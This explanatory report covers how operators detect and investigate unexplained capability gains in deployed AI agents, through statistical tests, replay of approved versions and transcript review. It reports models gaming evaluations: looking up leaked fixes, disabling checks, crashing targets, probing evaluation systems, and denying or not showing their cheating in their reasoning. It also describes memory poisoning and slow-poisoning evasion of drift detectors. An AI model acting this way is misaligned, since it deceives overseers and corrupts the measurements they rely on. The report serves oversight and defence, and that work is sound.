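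A practical way to check the test is to compare the approved system with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test on two samples from the same model. If a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm on 15% of these comparisons, its standard error is too small. The same paper cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error in the 400-task example were 40% too small, correcting it would lower z from 3.0 to 1.8.

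### The smallest gain a panel can detect

Repeated runs reduce noise, but how many an operator needs depends on what the operator wants to show. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that arises when a model gives different answers to the same question from the noise that comes from the choice of test questions. Only the first kind matters for showing that a system has changed on these 400 tasks, and repeated runs reduce it. To claim that the system has become better at programming in general, the operator must also account for the choice of tasks, and rerunning the same tasks does not reduce that noise.

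Wang found that in paired comparisons, the noise from variation in a model's answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated answers makes a real gain easier to detect. In one comparison of two models in training on SWE-bench Verified, a paired test on single answers gave a z-score of 1.7. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

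For a fixed panel, Miller's formula for the smallest detectable gain reduces to:

smallest gain = 2.8 × √(v ÷ n × (1 ÷ K₁ + 1 ÷ K₂))

Here n is the number of tasks, K₁ the number of baseline runs and K₂ the number of new runs. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain. The term v is the average variance of a single attempt at a task, which equals half the share of tasks that switch between two runs of an unchanged system. If 16% switch, v is 0.08 and the score from one run of 400 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, close to what Bjarnason and colleagues measured on a slightly larger set.

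| Tasks | Baseline runs | New runs | Total attempts | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 1 | 400 | 12.0 points |
| 50 | 7 | 7 | 700 | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 800 | 5.6 points |
| 400 | 5 | 5 | 4,000 | 2.5 points |

The first row matches the company's weekly plan. The figures are stricter than a significance threshold such as Marginlab's, because when the true gain equals the threshold, the measured gain exceeds it only about half the time.

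The table is optimistic because it leaves out anything that disturbs a whole run at once. If server conditions move every score by a point from day to day, adding tasks or runs on the same afternoon won't average out that shift. The operator has to spread the runs over several days.

### Gains that build up slowly

A gain of two points would usually go unnoticed in any one run of the 400-task panel. If it persists, though, the evidence accumulates. The cumulative-sum rule, which goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page on factory inspection, keeps a running total of it:

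S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − allowance)

The score in week t is x(t). The allowance is a small amount that the score must exceed before it counts as evidence, and the total never falls below zero, so a long run of poor weeks cannot cancel a later gain. The operator receives an alert when S passes a chosen limit. With a baseline of 62, an allowance of 1 and a limit of 5, eight invented weeks might look like this:

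| Week | Pass rate (%) | Pass rate − 62 − 1 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 64.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 64.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 64.25 | 1.25 | 5.75 (alert) |

No single week was more than 2.5 points above the baseline, which would not have been significant on its own.

The software company SAS describes choosing the limit and allowance by the average run length, the expected number of measurements before an alert. This number should be high when nothing has changed and low after a real shift. If each week's score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a standard approximation suggests that this rule would give a false alert about once every 15 years and take an average of about six weeks to detect a true gain of two points.

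Those figures depend heavily on the baseline. If the true pass rate was 63% and an unlucky approval run put it at 62%, the allowance is already used up, and the expected time to a false alert drops from 15 years to about five months. The baseline should be an average of many runs. It should also stay fixed, as in the company's plan, or it will rise along with a slow gain and hide it. Even then, a lasting gain smaller than the allowance may go undetected for a very long time.

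### Checking every day

An operator who checks often will see many false alarms. With 20 panels, a daily check of each and a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator can expect 20 × 365 × 0.01 = 73 a year. Even a result at least as extreme as the z of 3.0, in either direction, would occur by chance about 20 times in those 7,300 checks.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day at 1%, each of the 20 panels gets a limit of 0.05%. That cuts the expected number of false alarms to fewer than four a year, but it makes real gains harder to detect. The smallest detectable gain for the 400-task panel, run once before and once after, rises from 5.6 points to 8.6.

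A second remedy is to rerun the panel after an alert. If the rerun is independent and has its own 1% limit, fewer than one of the 73 false alarms should remain in an average year. The rerun has to happen on another day, because whatever disturbed the first run may otherwise disturb it too. The operator must also judge the rerun without adding in the result that caused the alert.

Neither remedy fully solves the problem of checking results as they arrive and stopping as soon as they look significant. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common practice, repeating a z-test at the 5% level after every new observation, and found that it raised false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

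Some tests remain valid however often the operator checks the results. In the 400-task example, the operator starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it each time a task switches, multiplying by 1.4 if the system newly solved the task and by 0.6 if it newly failed. These multipliers compare the hypothesis that 70% of switches are gains with the hypothesis that half are (0.7 ÷ 0.5 and 0.3 ÷ 0.5). If the system hasn't changed, gains and failures are equally likely, so the multipliers average 1 and the score has no tendency to grow. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, the alarm limit is 1 divided by the permitted false-alarm rate. An unchanged system has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20 and at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

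With 44 newly solved tasks and 20 newly failed, the score ends at 1.4⁴⁴ × 0.6²⁰ ≈ 98. That passes the 5% limit but narrowly misses the 1% limit, although the ordinary paired test gave a chance of 0.3%. The result is weaker because this method lets the operator check the score after every task. The operator has to choose the 70% before seeing any results.

Continuing such a test for months raises the baseline problem again. If the system scored low by chance in the approval run, every later comparison will be biased toward showing a gain. Li's monitor, which looks for falls in quality, counts a drop as evidence only if it exceeds 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly to allow for errors in the baseline. A monitor for gains could likewise require a rise of more than 0.05.

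Li's main concern was a different source of false alarms. When a language model grades the answers, a more lenient grader produces an apparent gain. Li has the current grader repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-graded answers. Changes in the monitored system cannot affect those answers, so a shift in their scores indicates that the grader has changed. This method caught a switch to another version of the grading model in all 60 test runs. By comparison, a Page–Hinkley detector, which is closely related to the cumulative sum, kept its false alarms within bounds but caught one real change in a grader only 8% of the time.

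### Changes that the average hides

An important change may affect only a few tasks. Suppose the 400 tasks fall into ten families of 40, and the system improves only at network configuration, where its passes rise from 12 to 24. It newly solves 14 of those tasks and newly fails 2, which gives a z of 3.0. Across the other nine families combined, it newly solves 25 tasks and newly fails 25. The overall score rises by only three points, with a z of about 1.5, so an operator who looked only at the total would dismiss the gain.

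Li found the same effect in a simulation where quality fell in only one topic. At all three sampling rates, a monitor that tracked topics separately detected a mild fall, while one that pooled all topics never did. Abbas and colleagues warn of a similar problem across customers, where a system can stay within a safety limit on average while one group experiences far more failures.

They also suggest recording the share of requests whose outcome changed between versions, in either direction. In the original example that share is 64 out of 400, or 16%, although the net gain is only 6%. If 32 tasks had switched each way, the share would still be 16% but the average would not have moved. Because random variation also makes tasks switch, the operator should compare this share with the share that switches between two runs of the approved system.

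Splitting the data by task family reduces statistical power. For a family of 40 tasks run once before and once after, the smallest detectable gain is about 18 points, compared with 5.6 for the whole panel. Testing all ten families with a Bonferroni correction raises that minimum to about 23 points. The 30-point jump in network configuration would probably still be detectable, but a 15-point jump probably would not. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting one model upgrade on a single task took about 21 runs of each version.

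An operator should therefore choose a few important task families in advance, such as tasks involving passwords or network access, rather than search every possible grouping after a strange result. Splitting the panel helps little against a hidden trigger, because nobody knows which inputs to group together. If one of the 400 tasks contained the trigger, it could move the average by at most a quarter of a point, and if none did, the trigger would stay hidden however the panel was divided.

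If one family of tasks shows a suspicious gain, the operator can retest that family alone. Ten more runs of its 40 tasks take as many attempts as one run of the full panel. However, the operator may no longer be able to rerun the old version, so the benefit depends on how many baseline runs already exist. The ten extra runs would lower the smallest detectable gain for the family from about 18 points to 13 with one baseline run, or to about 6 with seven.

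## Ruling out ordinary causes

Once repeated runs have shown that a gain is real, the investigator should look for a recorded change that could have caused it, checking the change history for everything the company controls and the provider's public notices from the period when the score rose. A likely cause fits the timing of the gain and affects the tasks that improved. A new search tool, for example, might explain better answers about recent software but probably not better arithmetic.

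### Gains that need no new model

The same model can accomplish much more in a better setting. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens.

An inference gain comes from using more computation while the model answers, usually through longer reasoning or repeated attempts. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

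A systems gain comes from better tools, instructions or surrounding software. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers.

An asset gain comes from something the developer did not have when testing the model. In a hypothetical example, a government gives a model its secret list of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues concede that such gains are very hard to estimate because outsiders can't see the assets. A company might see a smaller gain of this kind when its coding agent gets access to old incident reports.

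Goemans and colleagues also discuss the objection that the underlying model still limits what tools and extra computation can achieve. Big Sleep and similar demonstrations mostly used models at or near the frontier. An investigator can use that limit, because a change of model becomes a more likely explanation if a deployed system starts solving tasks that nobody has managed with the same model under any setup.

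### Causes missing from the company's own records

A capability gain may come from a change the provider made. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the company reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on January 10 and accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting too. It restored that setting on February 4. Someone who measured a baseline in late January could have seen a gain in February with the same model name and setting.

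Users may also have started sending easier requests. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of simple requests and 40% of hard ones. If the share of simple requests rises from half to three-quarters, overall success rises from 60% to 70% although the system has not changed. A fixed task panel rules this out. Without one, an analyst can reweight old requests to resemble the new mix and see how much of the gain remains. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to divide a change in performance among several shifts in the data. The paper also shows that two different causes can produce exactly the same change, so the analyst has to know something about how the data is generated.

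Accumulated memory may also explain a gain, since an agent that keeps notes on a company's software may get better at repairing it. The monitoring plan for the coding agent starts every panel run from a saved copy of the memory, so these notes could improve daily work without raising the panel score. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to estimate how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in an agent's behaviour. It also cites attacks in which a few crafted records were enough to hijack an agent. An investigator who traces a gain to memory should therefore read the entries before closing the investigation.

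| Possible cause | Record to check | Test |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | Token counts and reasoning settings | Rerun with the old budget |
| Better tools or instructions | Version history and tool-call logs | Restore the old ones |
| New data or other assets | Access permissions and retrieval logs | Withdraw the access |
| Provider update | Release notes and fingerprint alerts | Run the old model version, if it still exists |
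| Easier requests | Request logs sorted by type | Run the fixed panel |
| Accumulated memory | Dated copies of the memory | Start from the approved copy |
| Learning during deployment | Training logs and dates of new versions | Run an earlier version |

### Systems that learn during deployment

Most deployed language models do not learn from their users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Under continual learning, the weights keep changing after deployment, so the evaluation gradually stops describing the model in use. An operator can delete a harmful document from stored memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

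The coding company Cursor already works partly this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how it retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns the reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and deploys it if there is no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

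Such a system is meant to improve steadily. A fixed baseline from approval day would soon trigger an alert at every check, so the operator needs a moving baseline, drawn from recent versions, to detect unusually large jumps.

But a moving baseline also adapts to an attacker. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector that learned a computer network's normal traffic pattern from recent data. It ordinarily missed 4% of the attacks they tested. An attacker who first added junk traffic, increasing the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, had a 50% chance of escaping detection because the detector had learned to treat the extra traffic as normal.

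A gradual gain in capability could go undetected. If an alert requires a jump of five points over the previous week, a system that improves by one point a week can gain 12 points in 12 weeks without triggering it. Gradual changes can happen without an attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users who object to its refusals. Many of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less.

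Slow poisoning does not always work, though. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied detectors for industrial equipment that operators retrain only on data that raised no alert, and found that neural-network detectors resisted gradual poisoning better. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tried to poison a malware classifier together with a detector that flags unfamiliar programs for human inspection. Adding more poisoned samples sometimes made the attack less successful, because the detector placed programs with the attacker's trigger farther from harmless software. Both papers concern detectors much simpler than a panel of agent tasks, so they offer limited reassurance.

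It is safer to keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing current inputs with a trusted "golden" reference, and an operator can do the same with scores. In the example above, a limit of five points over the approved version would produce an alert after about five weeks. A person would then review everything the system had learned since approval and decide whether to approve a new reference version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly proposes limiting how far a system may drift before somebody must evaluate it again, and keeping detailed logs of what it learned.

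Reviewers should look at behaviour as well as scores. At one point, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because its training never penalised it for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues say editing rates would have fallen sharply if they had not caught the problem through monitoring.

### Replaying the last approved version

A recorded change with the right date is only a plausible explanation, and an investigator who stops there may miss the real cause. In April 2026, Anthropic restored Claude Code's higher reasoning setting and, three days later, fixed a separate bug. The software was supposed to discard the agent's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning on every later turn, so the agent lost the record of why it was doing things. A customer who noticed an improvement in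 mid-April might have credited the reasoning setting, even if the bug fix had done more to improve that customer's long, interrupted sessions.

The way to test an explanation is to reverse the change and see whether the gain disappears:

1. Freeze the current state. Copy the instructions, tools, memory, settings and logs, and the weights if the company holds them. Stop any learning in the copy.
2. Run the same tasks on the frozen copy and on the last approved version, alternating between them over the same few days.
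3. Restore one changed component in the frozen copy to its approved state and run the tasks again. Leave it restored and move on to the next component, until the gain disappears.
4. Add the recorded changes to the approved version and check that the gain comes back.

Working on a copy preserves the evidence and lets people keep using the system, unless the company has other reasons to shut it down. If the approved version now scores as high as the current one, the cause is probably something they share, such as the grader, the test machines or the provider's service. Regrading the answers saved on approval day can show whether the grader is the cause.

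The replay also has to reproduce the conditions in which the gain appeared. A panel that ran each task in a fresh session would never have triggered Claude Code's bug, so it would have shown no gain when Anthropic fixed it.

### Taking apart a 12-point gain

Suppose an agent passed 62% of a 400-task panel when the company approved it and now passes 74%. The change history contains two likely causes, a new search tool and a longer token budget. The company runs each configuration ten times, with these invented results:

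| Configuration | Pass rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Current system | 74% | |
| Search tool removed | 65% | −9 points |
| Search tool removed and old token budget restored | 63% | −2 points |
| Last approved version | 62% | −1 point |

The search tool accounts for 9 points and the token budget for 2. With both recorded changes reversed, the system should match the approved version, but an unexplained one-point gain remains.

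A one-point gain on a 400-task test could easily be noise. If 16% of tasks switch between two runs of an unchanged system, the standard error of the difference after ten runs of each version is about 0.6 points. Detecting a true one-point gain reliably would take about 32 runs of each version, or 25,600 attempts. A quicker check is to see which tasks improved, since one point is a net gain of only four tasks. If the four are unrelated, the gain is probably not worth pursuing, but if they all involve stolen passwords, the company should retest that family of tasks.

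The 9-to-2 split also depends on the order in which the company reversed the changes. Search results are long, so an agent with the old token budget may run out of room before it can use them. A test of all four combinations might give:

| | Old token budget | Longer token budget |
|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 63% | 65% |
| Search tool | 68% | 74% |

If the company shortens the budget first, the score falls by 6 points, and removing the search tool then lowers it by only 5 more. The search tool therefore accounts for 9 points in one order and 5 in the other. Both figures are correct, because part of the gain requires both changes.

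One solution is to average over every possible order. The result is called a Shapley value, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Here it gives the search tool (9 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7 points and the token budget (2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4. The number of tests grows quickly, because n changed components have 2ⁿ combinations. If all six layers of a deployed system had changed, ten runs of 400 tasks for each of the 64 combinations would take 256,000 attempts. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which estimates the importance of an agent's tools, tests only a sample of the combinations, which makes its estimates somewhat less accurate.

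Real agents show such interactions. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On a question-answering benchmark scored from 0 to 1, adding reasoning instructions to a small model lowered the score by 0.068 when the model had only tools, but raised it by 0.094 when the model also had planning and reflection. These are among the largest reversals in 325 comparisons, and none of the largest was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Across all 32 combinations, adding up the components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation. In a smaller test on the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences were no larger than noise. Order may therefore matter less than the invented example suggests, although Liu did not test long programming tasks.

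For a security investigation, the exact split of the gain among the recorded changes matters less than the amount they leave unexplained. In the example, the recorded changes account for 11 points in either order and leave one point unexplained. But an interaction can also hide an unrecorded change. Suppose an intruder has also substituted a model that is much better at using search results but otherwise about the same. Removing the search tool would erase most of the gain, so the tool would seem to explain it. Adding the recorded changes to the approved version, as in step 4, would expose the problem. If those changes explain 11 points, the approved version should rise to about 73%, so a rise to only 67% would mean that something else has changed.

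Even a fully explained gain may need a security check. If a new search tool explains the gain, for example, an intruder could have added that tool. The company should confirm that a named person approved each change that contributed to the gain.

### What customers of hosted models can establish

A company that rents its model can replay its own earlier instructions, tools and memory, but it cannot restore the provider's old serving software, so it has to test both its old and new configurations on the provider's current service. If the two score equally well, and the grader and test machines have not changed, the company can reasonably conclude that the gain came from the provider. It still won't know what the provider changed or whether the change was authorised.

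The model ID helps narrow down the ordinary causes. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind each model ID stay fixed, while the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change. Anthropic calls an infrastructure update the most likely cause of an unexpected difference. That may well be true, but customers have to rely on Anthropic's statement that the weights are the same.

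Other model names are designed to point to different models over time. In October 2026, OpenAI updated `chat-latest`, which always points to the latest model in ChatGPT. A customer who used that name and noticed a gain could check it against the public record of the update, but a fixed version would be better for any system that needs a stable baseline.

Providers eventually shut down fixed model versions. OpenAI gives customers notice before shutting down a model, lists shutdown dates in its interface and sometimes sells dedicated access afterwards. Customers should use the notice period to collect extra baseline runs.

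*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a three-part procedure for customers to test updates before adopting them. The customer writes a production contract, which sets measurable requirements such as a 95% pass rate on database code. It groups its tests by type of risk and scores each group separately. If any group misses its requirement, a compatibility gate blocks the update and calls for a review.

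The trial behind the proposal was small, with 25 prompts, seven Claude models and three to five runs of each prompt. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest a silent infrastructure change as the cause, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness could also explain the result. They acknowledge that customers usually cannot tell whether a change in behavior comes from new weights, a revised safety policy, different serving software or chance.

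The proposal works best when the customer can choose when to move to a new version, because a gate cannot stop a provider from changing the service behind an existing name. The gates also test for failures, so a model that suddenly became much better at breaking into networks would pass all of them. The contract also needs an upper limit on performance to catch such a gain, at least for dangerous tasks that the approved system could not do.

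## Checking whether the system cheated

If no recorded change accounts for a gain, the investigator should check how the system passed the tasks it used to fail. Automatic graders usually check only the final result, such as whether a program's tests pass. A system that finds a copy of the answer therefore gets the same score as one that solves the problem, so its score can rise without any gain in ability. Some gains that seem explained also need this check. In the earlier example of a 12-point gain, the new search tool accounted for most of the rise, but the agent could have used it to read documentation or to look up the answers.

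### Leaked answers and fooled graders

In a write-up by Hamin and Edelman, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, divides cheating on evaluations into two kinds. The first is solution contamination, in which a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. The second is grader gaming, in which a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing what the task intended.

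CAISI found both kinds of cheating by OpenAI models on SWE-bench Verified. o3 looked up newer versions of the software, which already contained the fix. o4-mini was asked to repair a bug that made an internal check fail, and it disabled the check. An investigator could discover o4-mini's cheating by reading the code it submitted. o3's code might have been good, so only a record of its actions would reveal the cheating. An agent can also cheat in either way by using access nobody granted it, and then the company may also have a security problem.

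CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for cheating that had led to a pass:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Kind of cheating | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code that contained the fix | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found published solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
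| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws), internal version | Crashed the target server without using the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it searched for cheating. Three language models read the transcript of each run, along with its score and the intended solution, and rated from 1 to 10 their confidence that the agent had cheated. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed each case in which the cheating succeeded. The rates are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

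Cheating rates also differ between models. The 0.2% average covers five models on 498 tasks each, but all five cases came from o4-mini, so its rate was 1%. If a provider switched to a model like that, cheating alone could add a percentage point to the score. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so a handful of faulty tasks could produce a gain that looks like a new skill.

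A newer audit found a much higher rate of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so the models honestly solved only 26.1% of the tasks. Cheating therefore produced a pass in about 15% of runs, some fifty times CAISI's rate for Cybench. More capable models may explain part of the difference, since the only models CAISI caught finding Cybench solutions online were the relatively recent o3 and GPT-5.

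Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the evaluation's own systems, which is more worrying for a security team.

### Attempts and successes

AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, used a broader definition. It counted any action, successful or not, that fell outside a task's scope or broke its rules and pursued a goal through a shortcut the task should not allow.

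Five models had to find hidden strings of characters in simulated computer systems. Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

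Cheating raises a score only when it succeeds, so these rates don't show how much of any gain came from cheating. Many attempts fail. In CAISI's logs, agents often tried to guess the hidden strings in Cybench and never succeeded. Some also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark restores its tests before grading. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

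AISI used a language model to search the full record of each run for cheating. It refined this monitor to reduce false positives and tested it on cases people had already identified. AISI warns that the monitor may still miss some cases, so these rates are also lower bounds.

Asking the model would be easier, but AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to write out its reasoning, left none for 87% of its cheating, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. An investigator should therefore rely mainly on records of what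 the agent did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, and give very little weight to a denial, though an admission may be useful.

### Passes that the agents had not earned

To find out how much of a score comes from cheating, it makes more sense to start with the runs that passed. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They called a pass unearned if it did not reflect a real solution to the intended task. They called an unearned pass a violation only if they had evidence that the agent knowingly used an improper method and that the method affected the grade. Other unearned passes came from weak grading. In one, the agent passed even though it had put its seven working tests in the wrong file.

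Luo and colleagues count each task once per model and treat a passed task as unearned if any of the model's passing attempts was unearned. By this count, 313 of 3,391 passed tasks, or about 9%, were unearned, including 196 violations. The share was 38% on SWE-Bench Pro and about 5% on the other four benchmarks combined. Many of the violations were possible because the agent could read the original fix in the software's version history.

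One language model judged each run, and a second challenged its judgement. If they disagreed, a third model decided. To check the process, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 cases, and on the full three-way label in 31. The automated judges gave the same label in all 31.

A perfect match on 31 runs is a fairly weak test because it is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%, as large as the share of unearned passes that the judges reported. The 31 runs were also the ones on which both people agreed, so they were probably the easier ones. On the simpler question of whether a pass was earned, the two people's agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect.

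The results still show that a score can be badly misleading. On 70 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 52 and the later Fable 5.1 passed 36. But 39 of Fable 5's passes were violations, compared with 4 of Fable 5.1's, so the number of legitimate passes rose from 13 to 32. A company that went back from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5 would have seen a large gain that came entirely from cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no violations on the benchmark, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 68% of the tasks it passed. Luo and colleagues do not attribute these declines in violations to better training, because the agents' access to version history and the internet may have differed between tests.

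### Scores on data the agent has not seen

A comparison of scores can also reveal cheating, even before anyone reads a transcript. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents three prediction tasks, each with a public test set and a held-out set that the agents never saw. Each task had a shortcut that improved the public score but was useless on the held-out data. In one task, the records might belong to different users, and the number to predict has three parts:

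target = learnable pattern + the user's own offset + noise

In one task, the same users appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up each user's past values instead of relying on the general pattern. This shortcut fails on the held-out set, which contains only new users. In another task, the correct labels are coin flips, so an agent that doesn't cheat cannot reliably score above 50%.

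Each of seven agents attempted 180 versions of the tasks. Language-model judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving the intended goal. On the task scored by accuracy, the median gap between public and held-out scores was 25 percentage points for runs judged to be cheating and 0.5 points for the rest. On the two tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap was 1.005 for runs judged to be cheating and 0.012 for the rest.

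A small gap is not evidence of cheating, since about 70% of the runs that the judges considered honest also did slightly worse on the held-out data. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps do not independently confirm the judges' verdicts, because the judges could see the held-out scores when they decided. A third judge, from a different model family than any of the agents, classed a similar share of runs (59.5%) as reward hacking.

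Held-out tasks expose only cheating that depends on something specific to the public tasks. An agent that can also look up answers to the held-out tasks, or can fool the grader on any task, may score as well on the held-out tasks as on the public ones.

### How to count a cheated pass

An investigator who finds cheating must decide how to score it, and that choice can greatly change the result. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, expressed as the hours a skilled person would need.

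| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate the ability of a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's software ability was not far beyond that of other leading models. An operator who changed the scoring rule between two measurements could have reported a more than twentyfold gain for a model that had not changed.

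METR found the model's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. METR could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to evade detection. The low rates of misbehaviour for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are welcome, but they don't rule out this possibility.

### Checking a suspicious gain

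The 400-task panel from the earlier example rose from 248 passes to 272, with 44 tasks newly solved and 20 newly failed. An investigator can check the gain in three steps:

1. Read the 44 newly passing runs first, because they produced the gain. Then read the approval-day runs of the 20 tasks that now fail, so that both versions face the same standard.
2. Close any shortcut that turns up, and rerun both the approved and current versions.
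3. Test both versions on fresh tasks.

A language model can do the first reading of the transcripts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with an oversensitive reviewer and then reducing its false alarms. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when they could compare against the intended solution. AISI and Meridian Labs have built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this work, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

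Suppose the investigator finds that the agent used leaked answers in 18 of the 44 newly passing runs and did not cheat in any of the 20 earlier ones. If the company counts those 18 as failures, 26 newly solved tasks remain against 20 newly failed. The gain shrinks from 6 points to 1.5, and z falls from 3.0 to about 0.9, so the remaining gain could easily be due to chance. If a clear gain had remained, the investigator should also have read the runs for tasks that passed both times, since the agent may have solved some honestly before and cheated on them now.

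The second step is necessary because an agent may cheat on tasks it could have solved anyway. Jain, of Cursor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor closed off the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That drop is large, but much smaller than it would have been if the model had needed every fix it retrieved. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

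Closing a shortcut can also remove legitimate help. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. It now runs its coding evaluations offline, but lets agents in hacking evaluations install packages and visit approved sites. Because restrictions can lower the score of a system that didn't cheat, the company has to test the approved version under the same restrictions as the current one. If the approved version's score falls from 62% to 61% and the current version's falls from 68% to 62.5%, the gain shrinks from 6 points to 1.5, which means most of it depended on the shortcut.

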